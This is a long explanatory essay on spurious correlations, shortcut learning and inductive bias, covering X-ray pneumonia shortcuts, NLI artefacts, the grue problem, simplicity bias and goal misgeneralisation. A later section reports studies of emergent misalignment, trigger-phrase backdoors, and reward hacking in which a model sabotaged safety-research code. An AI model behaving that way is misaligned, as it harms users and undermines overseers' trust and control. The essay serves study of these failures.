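The method requires someone to label each training image with its background, so it protects only against features that people have already thought of. It would also have failed if the correlation had been perfect, because there would have been no waterbirds on land to give extra weight to. Developers can make substantial progress against an imperfect correlation by making better use of the data they have, but a perfect one requires new cases or a learner whose inductive bias happens to favour the intended concept.

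### The hospital in the X-ray

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found an imperfect correlation between hospital and pneumonia in real medical data. They trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American hospitals, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. The rate of pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the NIH. They then tested the network on new X-rays from both hospitals and from a hospital network in Indiana.

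The study measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network scored 0.931 on pooled X-rays from the two training hospitals but 0.815 in Indiana. A rule that ignored the image and scored patients only by their hospital would have reached 0.861 on the pooled test. This is because, judging by the reported rates, the X-ray with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the one without it comes from the NIH in nearly three-quarters of the possible pairs.

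When all the X-rays come from one hospital, the network can't use the hospital's identity as a clue. On tests like that, the same network scored 0.805 (Mount Sinai) and 0.733 (NIH). The Indiana score is similar, so the network doesn't seem to have been any worse at reading X-rays from Indiana. The pooled test had overstated how well it could read X-rays in general.

Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify hospitals, and it identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH, partly by detecting a metal token that technicians place on the patient. This is the study's best-known result, but it shows only that the X-rays contained information the pneumonia network could have used. Later accounts, including that of Geirhos and colleagues, mistakenly present it as something the pneumonia network had learned.

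For stronger evidence that networks use the hospital to predict pneumonia, Zech and colleagues varied the correlation between the two. They assembled training groups of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, each with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the trained network scored 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the score rose to 0.899 on the pooled test and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The fall is less certain than the rise because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia.

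### Answering from half the question

Researchers can also look for a spurious correlation by withholding input that a model should need. In natural language inference, nobody should be able to tell whether a premise entails a hypothesis without seeing the premise. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, trained a small language model on SNLI, a set of about 550,000 sentence pairs whose premises are photo captions. The model reached 89.4% accuracy with both sentences. The same kind of model trained on the hypotheses alone reached 61.6%, well above the 33.3% expected by chance.

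The clues come from the people who wrote the hypotheses. A writer asked to contradict "A boy in a large pool" can save effort by negating it, as in "Nobody is in a pool". A writer who needs a sentence that follows from the caption can easily replace a dog in a field with an animal outside. Writers who need a sentence that may or may not be true often add a purpose, such as practising for a competition.

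Some of these correlations are perfect and others are not. The phrase "nobody is" occurs 1,784 times in the training hypotheses, always with the label "contradiction". The premise "The pool is empty" with the hypothesis "Nobody is in the pool" would be a counterexample, but the training data contain nothing like it. "Is sleeping" has the label "contradiction" in 86% of its 3,737 occurrences, which leaves about 520 counterexamples.

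Román Jaimes argues that 61.6%, not 33.3%, should be the baseline for judging a model on this dataset, and that any score between the two probably reflects spurious correlations. That seems right as a warning about the dataset, but it doesn't show how the model given both sentences reached 89.4%, since that model may have answered the easy pairs by comparing the sentences properly.

One can test whether a model uses a feature by removing it and seeing what changes. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model edit sentence pairs to remove a suspicious feature without changing the correct label, then checked whether the classifier became less confident in the label that the feature suggests. Of ten features correlated with a label in MNLI, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, on six. In sentiment classification, the same procedure found no feature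 that the classifiers relied on. A correlation between a feature and a label in a dataset therefore doesn't show that a model relies on the feature.

### What counts as spurious?

In statistics, a correlation between two variables is spurious if neither affects the other and the link is due to chance or a common cause. Machine-learning researchers mostly use the word differently. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed the literature and found very few papers that used a causal definition. Researchers instead called a correlation spurious because it was irrelevant to the task, failed to generalise to new data, wasn't one a person would use, or was socially harmful.

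For the hospitals, all three senses agree. Being X-rayed at Mount Sinai doesn't give anyone pneumonia, the link disappears elsewhere, and no doctor wants a diagnosis that rests on it. But the senses can also disagree:

| Correlation | Causal? | Stable? | Wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital and pneumonia | no | no | no |
| Brightness of the night and tides | no | yes | yes, for predicting tides |
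| Chest tube and collapsed lung | yes | yes, across hospitals | no, for diagnosing new patients |

Bell and Wang use the tides as an example. The phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so a statistician would call the correlation between the two spurious. But the correlation is also a stable fact of nature, and a model could use the brightness of the night to predict tides reasonably well.

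The chest tube example comes from a warning by Zech and colleagues. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so a network trained on X-rays of treated patients may learn to detect the tube. Because the collapsed lung is the reason for the tube, the link should hold wherever doctors follow the same practice. The network could therefore pass a test at a new hospital and still be useless in an emergency department, where patients arrive without tubes.

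Like "co-extensive", "stable" means little until someone specifies a range. The link between tube and lung is stable across hospitals but not across stages of treatment. For deciding which concept a model has learned, it matters most whether the correlation holds across the situations where the model is used, because a shortcut and the intended concept give different answers where it fails. People may also have good reasons to forbid a stable correlation, such as one between gender and past hiring decisions, but that is a separate objection.

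In language, context can reverse the contribution of almost any word, so some researchers have proposed treating every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, responds with the example "The pizza was amazing". Both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with favourable reviews. Changing "pizza" to "movie" keeps this review favourable, but changing "amazing" to "greasy" does not.

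Eisenstein also shows that a word can matter without being correlated with the label. Suppose that half of the favourable reviews contain a negation ("wasn't disappointing") and so do half of the unfavourable ones ("wasn't great"). Then neither the negation nor the adjective predicts the label by itself, yet removing the negation reverses the verdict. The label is an XOR of the two, as in the pixel example, except that here the XOR is the intended concept. Training a model to disregard "not" would ruin it. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that features like this, which the label does depend on, are the more common kind in language tasks. Eisenstein concludes that no definition of "spurious" is much use without knowledge of the subject, and the chest tube example supports this.

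### Shortcuts in current language models

The half-input test can be adapted to models that accept images. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, gave four leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, the questions from six visual benchmarks without the images. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy, and they often described the missing image as if they had seen it. Asadi and colleagues also fine-tuned a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

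The 70–80% figure is accuracy without images divided by accuracy with them, with no correction for guessing. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scored 80% with images and guessed without them would still keep 62.5% of its accuracy. Guessing can't explain the text-only model's success, though, so it must have found clues in the wording of the questions. The result also depends heavily on the benchmark. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models scored only 1–9% without the images on a different set of questions. Both studies are better evidence about the benchmarks than about whether models ignore images they receive.

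A model that answers correctly from half the input may not be using a shortcut. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave twelve language models the answer options of multiple-choice questions without the questions. All of them did well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% right on a test of school science. The written reasoning of three of the models included some crude tricks. When the options were a car engine and three things found in a kitchen, one model correctly chose the engine because it was the odd one out. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose a glass bottle and was wrong.

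More often, the models recalled relevant facts, eliminated false statements or tried to infer the missing question. In the science answers where a model guessed at the question, the guess matched the original in 83% of the correct answers and 9% of the wrong ones. Reconstructing a missing question takes some of the knowledge the test is meant to measure. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, and Balepur and colleagues treat it only as soft evidence, although it passed their checks.

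*When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) applies the removal test to single answers from models that reason before answering. It counts the reasoning as a shortcut if the model answers correctly when the prompt contains a hint and wrongly when the hint is removed, even if the written steps look plausible.

*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence that a feature can displace an ability. The researchers had six open models, with up to 12 billion parameters, judge whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct. Each solution ended with a remark that the user thought it correct, thought it incorrect or was unsure. In the fine-tuning data, one of the three remarks accompanied 95% of the incorrect solutions and 5% of the correct ones, and the researchers reversed these rates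 in the test data.

The fine-tuned models had an average AUC of 0.062 on the reversed test, so they nearly always ranked an incorrect solution above a correct one. When Matton and colleagues deleted the user's remark, the AUC rose to 0.659. The models could therefore tell good solutions from bad ones to some extent, but the user's opinion overrode that ability whenever it was present. The fine-tuning data was not the only cause, since the same models scored only 0.113 on the reversed test without fine-tuning.

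The pattern was different in a second task, telling attorneys from paralegals by their biographies, where the cue was gender. The models scored 0.762 on the reversed test without fine-tuning but 0.271 after fine-tuning on data with the 95% link, so most of their reliance on gender came from the fine-tuning data.

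## Which of the rules that fit does a model learn?

When two rules fit the training data equally well, something other than that data must determine which one a learner adopts. Philosophers who tried to answer Goodman's puzzle about green and grue looked for this factor in people, and their answers have counterparts in machine learning.

### Answers to Goodman

Goodman himself appealed to habit. People have often used "green", and other words that apply to the same things, in past predictions and have almost never used "grue", so he called "green" better entrenched. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his rule is that a hypothesis is projectible, or fit for prediction, if some of its cases have supported it, none has contradicted it, some remain unexamined, and it overrides every hypothesis that conflicts with it. When two conflicting hypotheses have the same record, the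 one with the better entrenched words overrides the other.

This is a fair description of how people predict, but it gives no reason to expect predictions made with often-used words to keep coming true, and Goodman thought nobody could give one. It also doesn't help with a network that starts from random weights, because that network has no history of predictions. A pretrained language model is different because its training text contains many predictions that people made with words like "green".

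Other philosophers locate the difference in the world. Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, relied on a distinction between natural properties and gerrymandered ones such as being grue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, he held that one property is more natural than another if it has a shorter and simpler definition in terms of the perfectly natural properties, which he expected physics to help identify. *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* sketches how naturalness could justify predictions. Someone who has seen many things of one kind share a feature may expect the rest to share it, provided the kind is natural in the right way and no evidence suggests that it is a bad basis for prediction.

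Measuring naturalness by length of definition causes problems, though. The philosopher Theodore Sider worried that "green" and "grue" might both need infinitely long definitions in the language of physics, which would make them equally natural. Pruss (2021) constructs a grue-like property that is more natural than green by this measure. Emeralds emit no visible light, so they are "emissively black". A thing is "eblite" if it exists wholly before 2100 and is emissively black, or exists wholly after 2100 and is emissively white. "Eblite" is easier to define in the language of physics than "green", because a definition of "green" has to combine emitted and reflected light under normal conditions. Yet nobody expects the emeralds of the next century to glow. A defender of Lewis could reply that "eblite" competes directly with "emissively black", which is simpler still. That reply works for this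 pair, but it limits naturalness to ranking rivals of the same kind.

The remaining answer is simplicity, but simplicity depends on the language of description. Lewis showed that any theory, however complicated, can be stated simply by introducing a predicate *F* that applies to all and only the things in worlds where the theory is true. The whole theory then becomes "everything is *F*". Scorzato discusses the same trick as an equation, Ξ = 0, where the symbol Ξ encodes every law of the theory. Lewis's remedy was to allow only perfectly natural properties in the basic vocabulary, so his account of simplicity depends on his account of naturalness.

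Scorzato's remedy is to define a theory's complexity as the length of its shortest formulation, counting only formulations whose basic quantities people can measure directly and with the same precision. His example is the joke conspiracy theory that the German city of Bielefeld does not exist. Its supporters must assume that people rarely lie, except those who claim to have lived in Bielefeld. They could hide the exception by defining "Ξ-people" as everyone else and saying that Ξ-people rarely lie. But this shorter formulation depends on measurements that nobody has, because every survey on any subject would have to ask whether the respondent had ever lived in Bielefeld.

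### The sparsity theorem

A neural network does have a fixed set of direct measurements, namely its inputs. Aaronson and colleagues, who devised the example of the red pixel, use this to turn a preference for simplicity into a theorem. Each case is a list of *n* features, and a rule is *k*-sparse if its verdict depends on at most *k* of them. Let *f* be the true rule and *h* any rule the learner might settle on, both *k*-sparse, and suppose that the number *m* of training cases satisfies

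$$m \ge C\,\frac{d + k\log n}{\epsilon}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta\,\epsilon}.$$

Here *C*, δ and ε have the same roles as in the older theorem about a single distribution, and *d* is the VC-dimension of the rules available for a fixed choice of *k* features. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every *k*-sparse rule *h* that is right on all the training cases is also right on a new case with probability at least 1 − ε. This holds for the training distribution and for any other distribution that matches it on the features that *f* or *h* uses. The other features can change arbitrarily, even to values that never occurred in training, which the older theorem does not cover.

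The term *k* log *n* comes from not knowing in advance which features matter. It grows slowly, only doubling when the number of features rises from a thousand to a million.

Training and use can match on the features of the true rule and the model can still fail, as the pixel example shows. If every pixel turns yellow while the mix of cats and dogs stays the same, the only feature the true rule *x* uses is unchanged, but *x* XOR *y* is always wrong. The guarantee for *x* XOR *y* covers only situations where the pixel stays red. Each rule that fits the data is therefore safe in its own set of situations, and the theorem does not identify the rule with the widest set.

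The new data also has to match the training data in how features occur together. A new collection of photographs could have as many cows and as much grass as the training data, but show the cows on beaches and the horses on grass. A classifier that relied on grass would then fail, even though each feature was as common as before.

Aaronson and colleagues apply the idea to a version of grue with two features, the time *t* and the type of stone *e*, which is 1 for an emerald and 0 for a sapphire. The rule "emeralds are green and sapphires are blue" depends on *e* alone. The grue rule reverses the colours after a certain date, so it depends on both features, and a learner restricted to 1-sparse rules can't adopt it.

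But which rule is sparse depends on the choice of basic features. If "grue" were a basic feature, the grue rule would be the sparse one. Aaronson and colleagues respond that a learner receives information through distinguished channels, such as sight and hearing, which they treat as given. This is plausible for time and colour but less helpful for photographs, because a network receives pixels and has no ready-made feature for "animal". Recognising a cat takes a great many pixels, so *x* and *x* XOR *y* are both far from sparse, and one more pixel makes little difference. Worse, if the colour of a single pixel did identify the animal in every training photograph, the sparsest rule would be the shortcut of checking that pixel.

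Subspace juntas answer part of the objection. A rule is a *k*-subspace junta if it depends on the input only through *k* weighted sums of the features:

$$h(x) = g(Wx),$$

where *W* is a table of weights with *k* rows and *g* is some function of the *k* sums. Suppose a rule depends only on a quantity *a*, but the sensors report *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. The rule now needs both readings, so it is no longer 1-sparse. It still needs only one weighted sum, half of each reading, so it remains a 1-subspace junta. The number *k* stays the same however someone rotates or mixes the features in this way.

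The extra freedom makes learning require more examples. Even for a class as simple as dividing the inputs with a single straight boundary, the VC-dimension grows in proportion to *n*. If *g* is a wave that alternates between 0 and 1, a free choice of weights can fit any labels on arbitrarily large sets of points. Subspace juntas protect against an arbitrary choice of axes, but they don't remove the grue problem, which comes from a perverse choice of concepts, because *x* XOR *y* is not a weighted sum of *x* and *y*, and grue is not a weighted sum of colour and time.

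In an experiment with American census data, a classifier that used fewer features transferred better to a new state. Aaronson and colleagues trained simple classifiers on about 81,000 Californians to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then tested them on about 59,000 Texans. They varied a penalty that forces the weights of less useful features to zero. With about 102 of the 711 features, the classifier scored 87.5% on held-out Californians and 86.8% on Texans. With about 702 features, it scored 87.6% and 77.3%. A developer could not have used the Californian scores to choose between the two classifiers. The features added as the penalty weakened included ones whose frequencies differed more between the two states, as the theory would suggest, but Aaronson and colleagues compared features one at a time and describe the result only as an association.

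### Can one kind of simplicity explain everything?

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, extends the preference for simplicity to every hypothesis about the data that can be written as a computer program. In outline, it gives a program of ℓ bits a starting weight of 2 to the power −ℓ and predicts by a weighted vote of all programs. If a program for "grue" needs 20 more bits than one for "green" to store the date, it starts with about a millionth of the weight. That ratio stays the same as long as both programs fit the data equally well. No computer can carry out the full procedure, because there is no general way to tell which programs will ever produce an answer.

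Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, argue that universal induction is still the right ideal for explaining modern AI. They begin from the counting argument and add that past success can't justify an inductive bias either, since learning which biases work is itself a learning problem with too many answers. They admit that any preference counts as simplicity in some language, so they replace simplicity with accessibility. A predictor is accessible if a short program can produce it using all the information the learner already has, which they call the learner's information vantage point.

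They illustrate this with a function on the whole numbers from 0 to 18, where arithmetic wraps around at 19. In the examples, the function turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. One rule that fits leaves every number unchanged, so it turns 0 into 0, as most people would guess. Another is *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11), which fits just as well but turns 0 into 9. One can write a method that picks the first rule after a single example, but picking the second takes all three examples because its formula contains 4, 8 and 11.

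Their main theorem compares the ideal predictor with any rival:

$$L(M^q,x)-L(\mu_p,x)\;\le\; I^q(p:x)+c.$$

*L* is the total prediction loss on the data *x*, *M*<sup>*q*</sup> is Solomonoff's predictor with access to the information *q*, and μ<sub>*p*</sub> is a rival predictor whose code is *p*. *I* is the information about *x* that *p* contains and *q* lacks, and *c* is a constant. A rival can therefore predict *x* much better than *M*<sup>*q*</sup> only if its code already contains information about *x* that *q* lacks.

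Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, doubts that any of this explains why neural networks generalise. He draws on an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam that no computable method can learn every computable pattern. For any such method, one can compute a sequence in which the method gives each actual next bit a probability of at most one half. Every real learner must therefore fail to learn some computable patterns, and the theory doesn't identify which ones. Two versions of Solomonoff's predictor, built on different universal computers, can also assign very different probabilities to the same data. And one can describe any learning method as an approximation to Solomonoff induction by choosing a suitable computer, so saying that networks approximate it tells us little.

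Both sides discuss evidence that networks have some bias towards simplicity. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof that, in wide networks, an unusually large share of the possible weight settings computes functions that much narrower networks could also compute. Sterkenburg discusses an experiment by Mingard and colleagues in which networks with random weights tended to compute functions that are simple as measured by a standard compression algorithm. He accepts that this may be a significant finding about one kind of network and one kind of simplicity, and wants researchers to ask what kinds of data that bias suits.

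Sterkenburg has the stronger case on the narrower question of which rival rule a model will learn, because no theorem about all programs establishes whether grass or the shape of a cow is more accessible to a particular network. But Ebtekar and colleagues usefully suggest treating the information in a pretrained model's weights as part of the vantage point. A rule that would be complicated for a new network may be simple for one already trained on much of the internet.

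### Ambiguous training, decisive tests

Researchers can measure a model's bias by training it on data that fit two rules and then testing it on cases where the rules give different answers. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) did this with English questions in *Does Syntax Need to Grow on Trees?* To turn "My walrus can giggle" into "Can my walrus giggle?", one could move either the main clause's auxiliary or the first auxiliary in the sentence to the front. The training questions fit both rules. But for "My walrus that will eat can giggle", the first rule gives "Can my walrus that will eat giggle?" and the second gives "Will my walrus that eat can giggle?"

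The networks read sentences word by word, and small design choices changed which rule they followed. Two common designs, the LSTM and the GRU, behaved differently, although neither has an obvious connection to grammar. In a second task, changing past-tense verbs to the present, a network could make the verb agree with its subject or with the nearest noun. Only networks that had each sentence's tree structure built in followed the grammatical rule consistently on both tasks.

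Later studies contradicted the conclusion that networks need built-in trees. *Coloring the Blank Slate* (Mueller, Frank and colleagues, 2022) found that ordinary language models learned the grammatical rule on such tasks when they had been pretrained, but not when they were trained from scratch. *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) found that even some models without pretraining learned it when training continued long after they had mastered sentences like those in the training set. Both results indicate that the rule a model learns depends on its training as well as its design.

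Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) varied the amount of pretraining in *Learning Which Features Matter*. They built 20 classification tasks, each pairing a linguistic feature with a surface feature. In one task, the training label matches both whether the main verb ends in "-ing" and whether the sentence contains "the". The model's label for a sentence such as "A cat that ate a fish is sleeping" shows which feature it has used, because the main verb ends in "-ing" but the sentence doesn't contain "the".

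They pretrained versions of the language model RoBERTa on between 1 million and 1 billion words and compared them with the public version, which had seen about 30 billion. Models with little pretraining could learn the linguistic features on unambiguous tasks, but they mostly used the surface features on ambiguous ones. Only the public model used the linguistic feature with any regularity, though not always. Testing whether a model can recognise a feature therefore doesn't show whether it will rely on that feature when an easier one is available.

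### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

Vision experiments show that networks can rely almost entirely on an easy feature. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) trained networks on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or a truck in the bottom half. In training, 0 always appeared with a car and 1 with a truck. The networks could learn to tell cars from trucks when trained on the vehicle pictures alone, but when trained on the combined images, they used only the digit. Shuffling the digits reduced their accuracy to about chance, while shuffling the vehicles had almost no effect.

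Simplicity bias is a network's tendency to learn a simple rule first and, in extreme cases, to use nothing else. It is one reason nobody expects a real network to learn *x* XOR *y*, which is more complicated than recognising the animal. A developer can't count on this bias to favour the intended concept, because it favours whichever rule is simplest for the network.

Gradient starvation is one mechanism that produces it. Consider a classifier with two features that both always indicate the correct label, a strong one of size 1 and a faint one of size 0.1. The classifier multiplies each feature *a*<sub>*i*</sub> by a weight *w*<sub>*i*</sub>, adds the results, and converts the sum into a probability *p* for the correct label. With the usual loss, −ln *p*, each training step changes a weight by

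$$\Delta w_i = \eta\,(1-p)\,a_i,$$

where η is the step size. If both weights start at zero, the weight on the strong feature grows ten times as fast. Since the feature is also ten times as large, it contributes a hundred times as much to the sum. By the time *p* reaches 0.99, the steps are a fiftieth of the size they had when the classifier was guessing. The strong feature has used up the error from which the faint one could have learned. On a diagnostic case where the two disagree, the strong one decides.

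Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Starvation*, analysed this effect in neural networks, which learn their features during training, so a starved feature may never develop properly. Their account fits the Waterbirds networks, because the background provided nearly all the evidence needed to classify the training images.

In the example above, both features predict the label perfectly. If the strong one is sometimes wrong, 1 − *p* stays large on the cases it gets wrong, and training keeps raising the weight of the faint one. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) studies this trade-off. The researchers generated data with two features and separately varied how well each predicted the label and how available it was, meaning how easily a network could extract it from the input. They compared each network's reliance on the features with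 the reliance that would have been best for prediction. Linear classifiers came fairly close to the best balance, but networks with a single hidden layer relied too heavily on the more available feature, even when it was the worse predictor. The researchers could also increase reliance on shortcuts in more natural images by changing the features' availability.

### Insecure code and the broad concept

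In the experiments so far, the easier rule was usually the cruder one. With a large language model, the easier rule can be much broader than the developers intended. For example, in *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with an undisclosed security flaw. The data fit both a narrow habit of writing insecure code and a broad character that harms the people it deals with. Questions unrelated to code are diagnostic cases that can distinguish the two.

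The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight such questions that the researchers had selected. For example, it said that AI should enslave humanity, or gave dangerous advice to someone who was bored. The original GPT-4o never gave misaligned answers to these questions. On a wider set of questions, fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%. The effect was weaker in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model, which gave misaligned answers to the eight questions around 5% of the time. In a later version of the study, published in *Nature* in 2026, the rate reached about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

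A control experiment supports the explanation in terms of concepts. The researchers kept the insecure code but had the user request it for a class on computer security. Fine-tuning on these examples produced almost no misaligned answers, so the insecure code alone was not enough to cause the effect. The assistant was now being helpful, so the data no longer fit a harmful character.

In another experiment, the assistant in the training examples wrote insecure code when the request contained a trigger phrase and secure code when it did not. After training, about half of the model's answers to the eight questions were misaligned when the questions included the trigger, compared with fewer than one in a thousand without it. The training data included examples with and without the trigger, and the model learned that distinction. The harmful behaviour also spread to other subjects, on which the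 data had no examples.

These figures don't show that the models had simply adopted the broad concept. A purely narrow habit would give 0% misaligned answers on the unrelated questions, and a consistently harmful character would give close to 100%. Most of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers were still acceptable. Betley and colleagues also found more misalignment when they asked for answers in a format resembling code, so the misalignment was still linked in some way to the original task.

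In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) investigated why a model learns the broad concept when the narrow habit would have been enough. They used models fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not reliably produce a model that gave bad advice only about medicine. They produced one by penalizing any change in the model's answers outside medicine, which showed that the model could represent the narrow solution.

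For a weight change of a given size, the broad solution achieved a lower loss on the medical training data than the narrow one. Random disturbances to the weights also damaged its performance less. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow model drifted back towards broad misalignment. The broad solution was therefore easier to reach and to stay in, even though a person would see it as a far larger change of character.

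A plausible reason is that a model learns to represent harmful characters during pretraining, from stories about villains and arguments with dishonest people, and fine-tuning may only need to strengthen those representations. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, found evidence for this inside GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. One pattern of activity, which was strongest on text by morally dubious characters, grew stronger after fine-tuning on harmful data. Artificially strengthening it made a normal model misaligned, and suppressing it made a fine-tuned model less misaligned.

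The broad concept can also be harmless. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to give outdated names for bird species. In other conversations, the models then behaved as if they lived in the nineteenth century, and one named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. "Use old names for birds" and "speak as someone from the nineteenth century" both fit every training example. The second rule departs much further from the model's usual behaviour, but pretraining had prepared the model to follow it.

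The same thing can happen without any deliberately harmful examples. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it in real coding environments where it could use them. They report that once the model learned to cheat, it also began to behave badly in unrelated tests. It tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time when asked to help with code for safety research. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared.

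## What happens when the learned concept is a goal?

A system that acts on a wrongly learned concept can do more damage than a classifier that mislabels a photograph, because it may spend hundreds of steps working skilfully towards the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an agent that moves through a simulated landscape of obstacles and coloured spheres. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The agent had to visit the spheres in an order that changed between episodes, gaining reward for each correct sphere and losing reward for each wrong one. During training, an expert bot often visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it.

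Shah and colleagues then tested the agent in two new situations. When they turned its view upside down, it lost its competence and got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still steered round the obstacles and followed its partner, even though this earned it repeated penalties. An agent that stood still or moved at random would usually have finished with a reward of 0 or 1, so the skilled agent did worse than an incompetent one. The agent had the information it needed, because its observations included its past rewards. But its partner had never been wrong during training, so the agent had not learned to choose between following its partner and visiting the spheres in the correct order.

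### Two definitions

The second failure is goal misgeneralisation. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) call the reward used in training the intended objective, and the reward an agent appears to pursue its behavioural objective. They say an agent's goal misgeneralises if, in a changed environment, the agent capably pursues something other than the intended objective and so earns little of the intended reward.

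To decide whether an agent is pursuing anything, they compare two explanations of τ, the path it takes. One treats the system as an agent with some objective *R*. The other treats it as a device, which responds to what it observes by a fixed rule *d* and has no objective. Each explanation averages over many possibilities:

$$P(\tau\mid\text{agent})=\sum_R q(R)\,P(\tau\mid R),\qquad P(\tau\mid\text{device})=\sum_d q(d)\,P(\tau\mid d).$$

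Here *q* is the weight each objective or rule has before anyone sees the path. The failure counts as goal misgeneralisation if the reward is low and the first probability is higher on average than the second. Langosco and colleagues tested this on artificial paths in a 20-by-20 grid. The probability that a path came from an agent was 0.9999 for paths that led straight to the goal's old position and about 0.07 for paths that mostly wandered at random.

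This works in a small grid because one can list every possible goal. In larger environments the sums quickly become impossible to compute, and Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that sensible starting weights are generally hard to choose. For the agents they trained on video games, they instead proposed a likely objective and checked whether the agents' behaviour fitted it.

Shah and colleagues also require that the system still be capable of the intended task in the new situation. A system is capable of a task if someone could get it to do the task well with a little tuning, such as a reworded prompt or a short round of fine-tuning. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it does that task well without tuning. A goal has misgeneralised if the system is capable of what the developers intended but its behaviour is consistent only with some other goal. The definition sets no exact limit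 on how much tuning is allowed, and Shah and colleagues call their notion of capability provisional. Several goals can also fit the same behaviour under this definition, and the system doesn't have to represent any of them internally.

This definition also applies outside reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a large language model, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as "j + o − 6". Each expression had two unknowns, and each example included questions about both values before the answer. When the model received "6 + 2", it responded "What's 6?" All ten examples were consistent with the goal of asking at least one question before answering. Shah and colleagues also suggest that Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network could be described as having the goal of detecting the hospital. But that network doesn't take steps towards an outcome, so calling its rule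 a goal adds little to calling it a shortcut.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, the only points in the game. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 automatically generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Training on varied levels helped the agent cope with new obstacles, but in every level an agent trying to get the coin would take the same route as one trying to go right.

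For the test, the researchers put the coin in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent avoided obstacles as skilfully as before, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes bump into it, so Langosco and colleagues also worked out how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. They show the rates only on a graph, where the trained agent missed the visible coin less often than this baseline, so the coin may have attracted it slightly. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, and their agent earned nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or invisible.

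The failure became much rarer when 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, and a larger share reduced it further. Shah and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly within the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere in a level.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and the agent later went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. They then trained agents with the cheese at random positions in a region around the corner. These agents still relied on location until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was not always in the corner.

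The two parts of the CoinRun agent may have learned different goals, neither of which was getting the coin. The actor chose the moves, and the critic guided the actor's training by estimating how much reward would follow from each situation. The critic gave its highest values to situations at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible, with no discernible difference between the two cases. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. If the actor had been aiming for the situations the critic valued most, it would have stopped at the wall. Instead it ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. The actor had learned to go right, while the critic had learned to value being at the wall, and in training both coincided with getting the coin.

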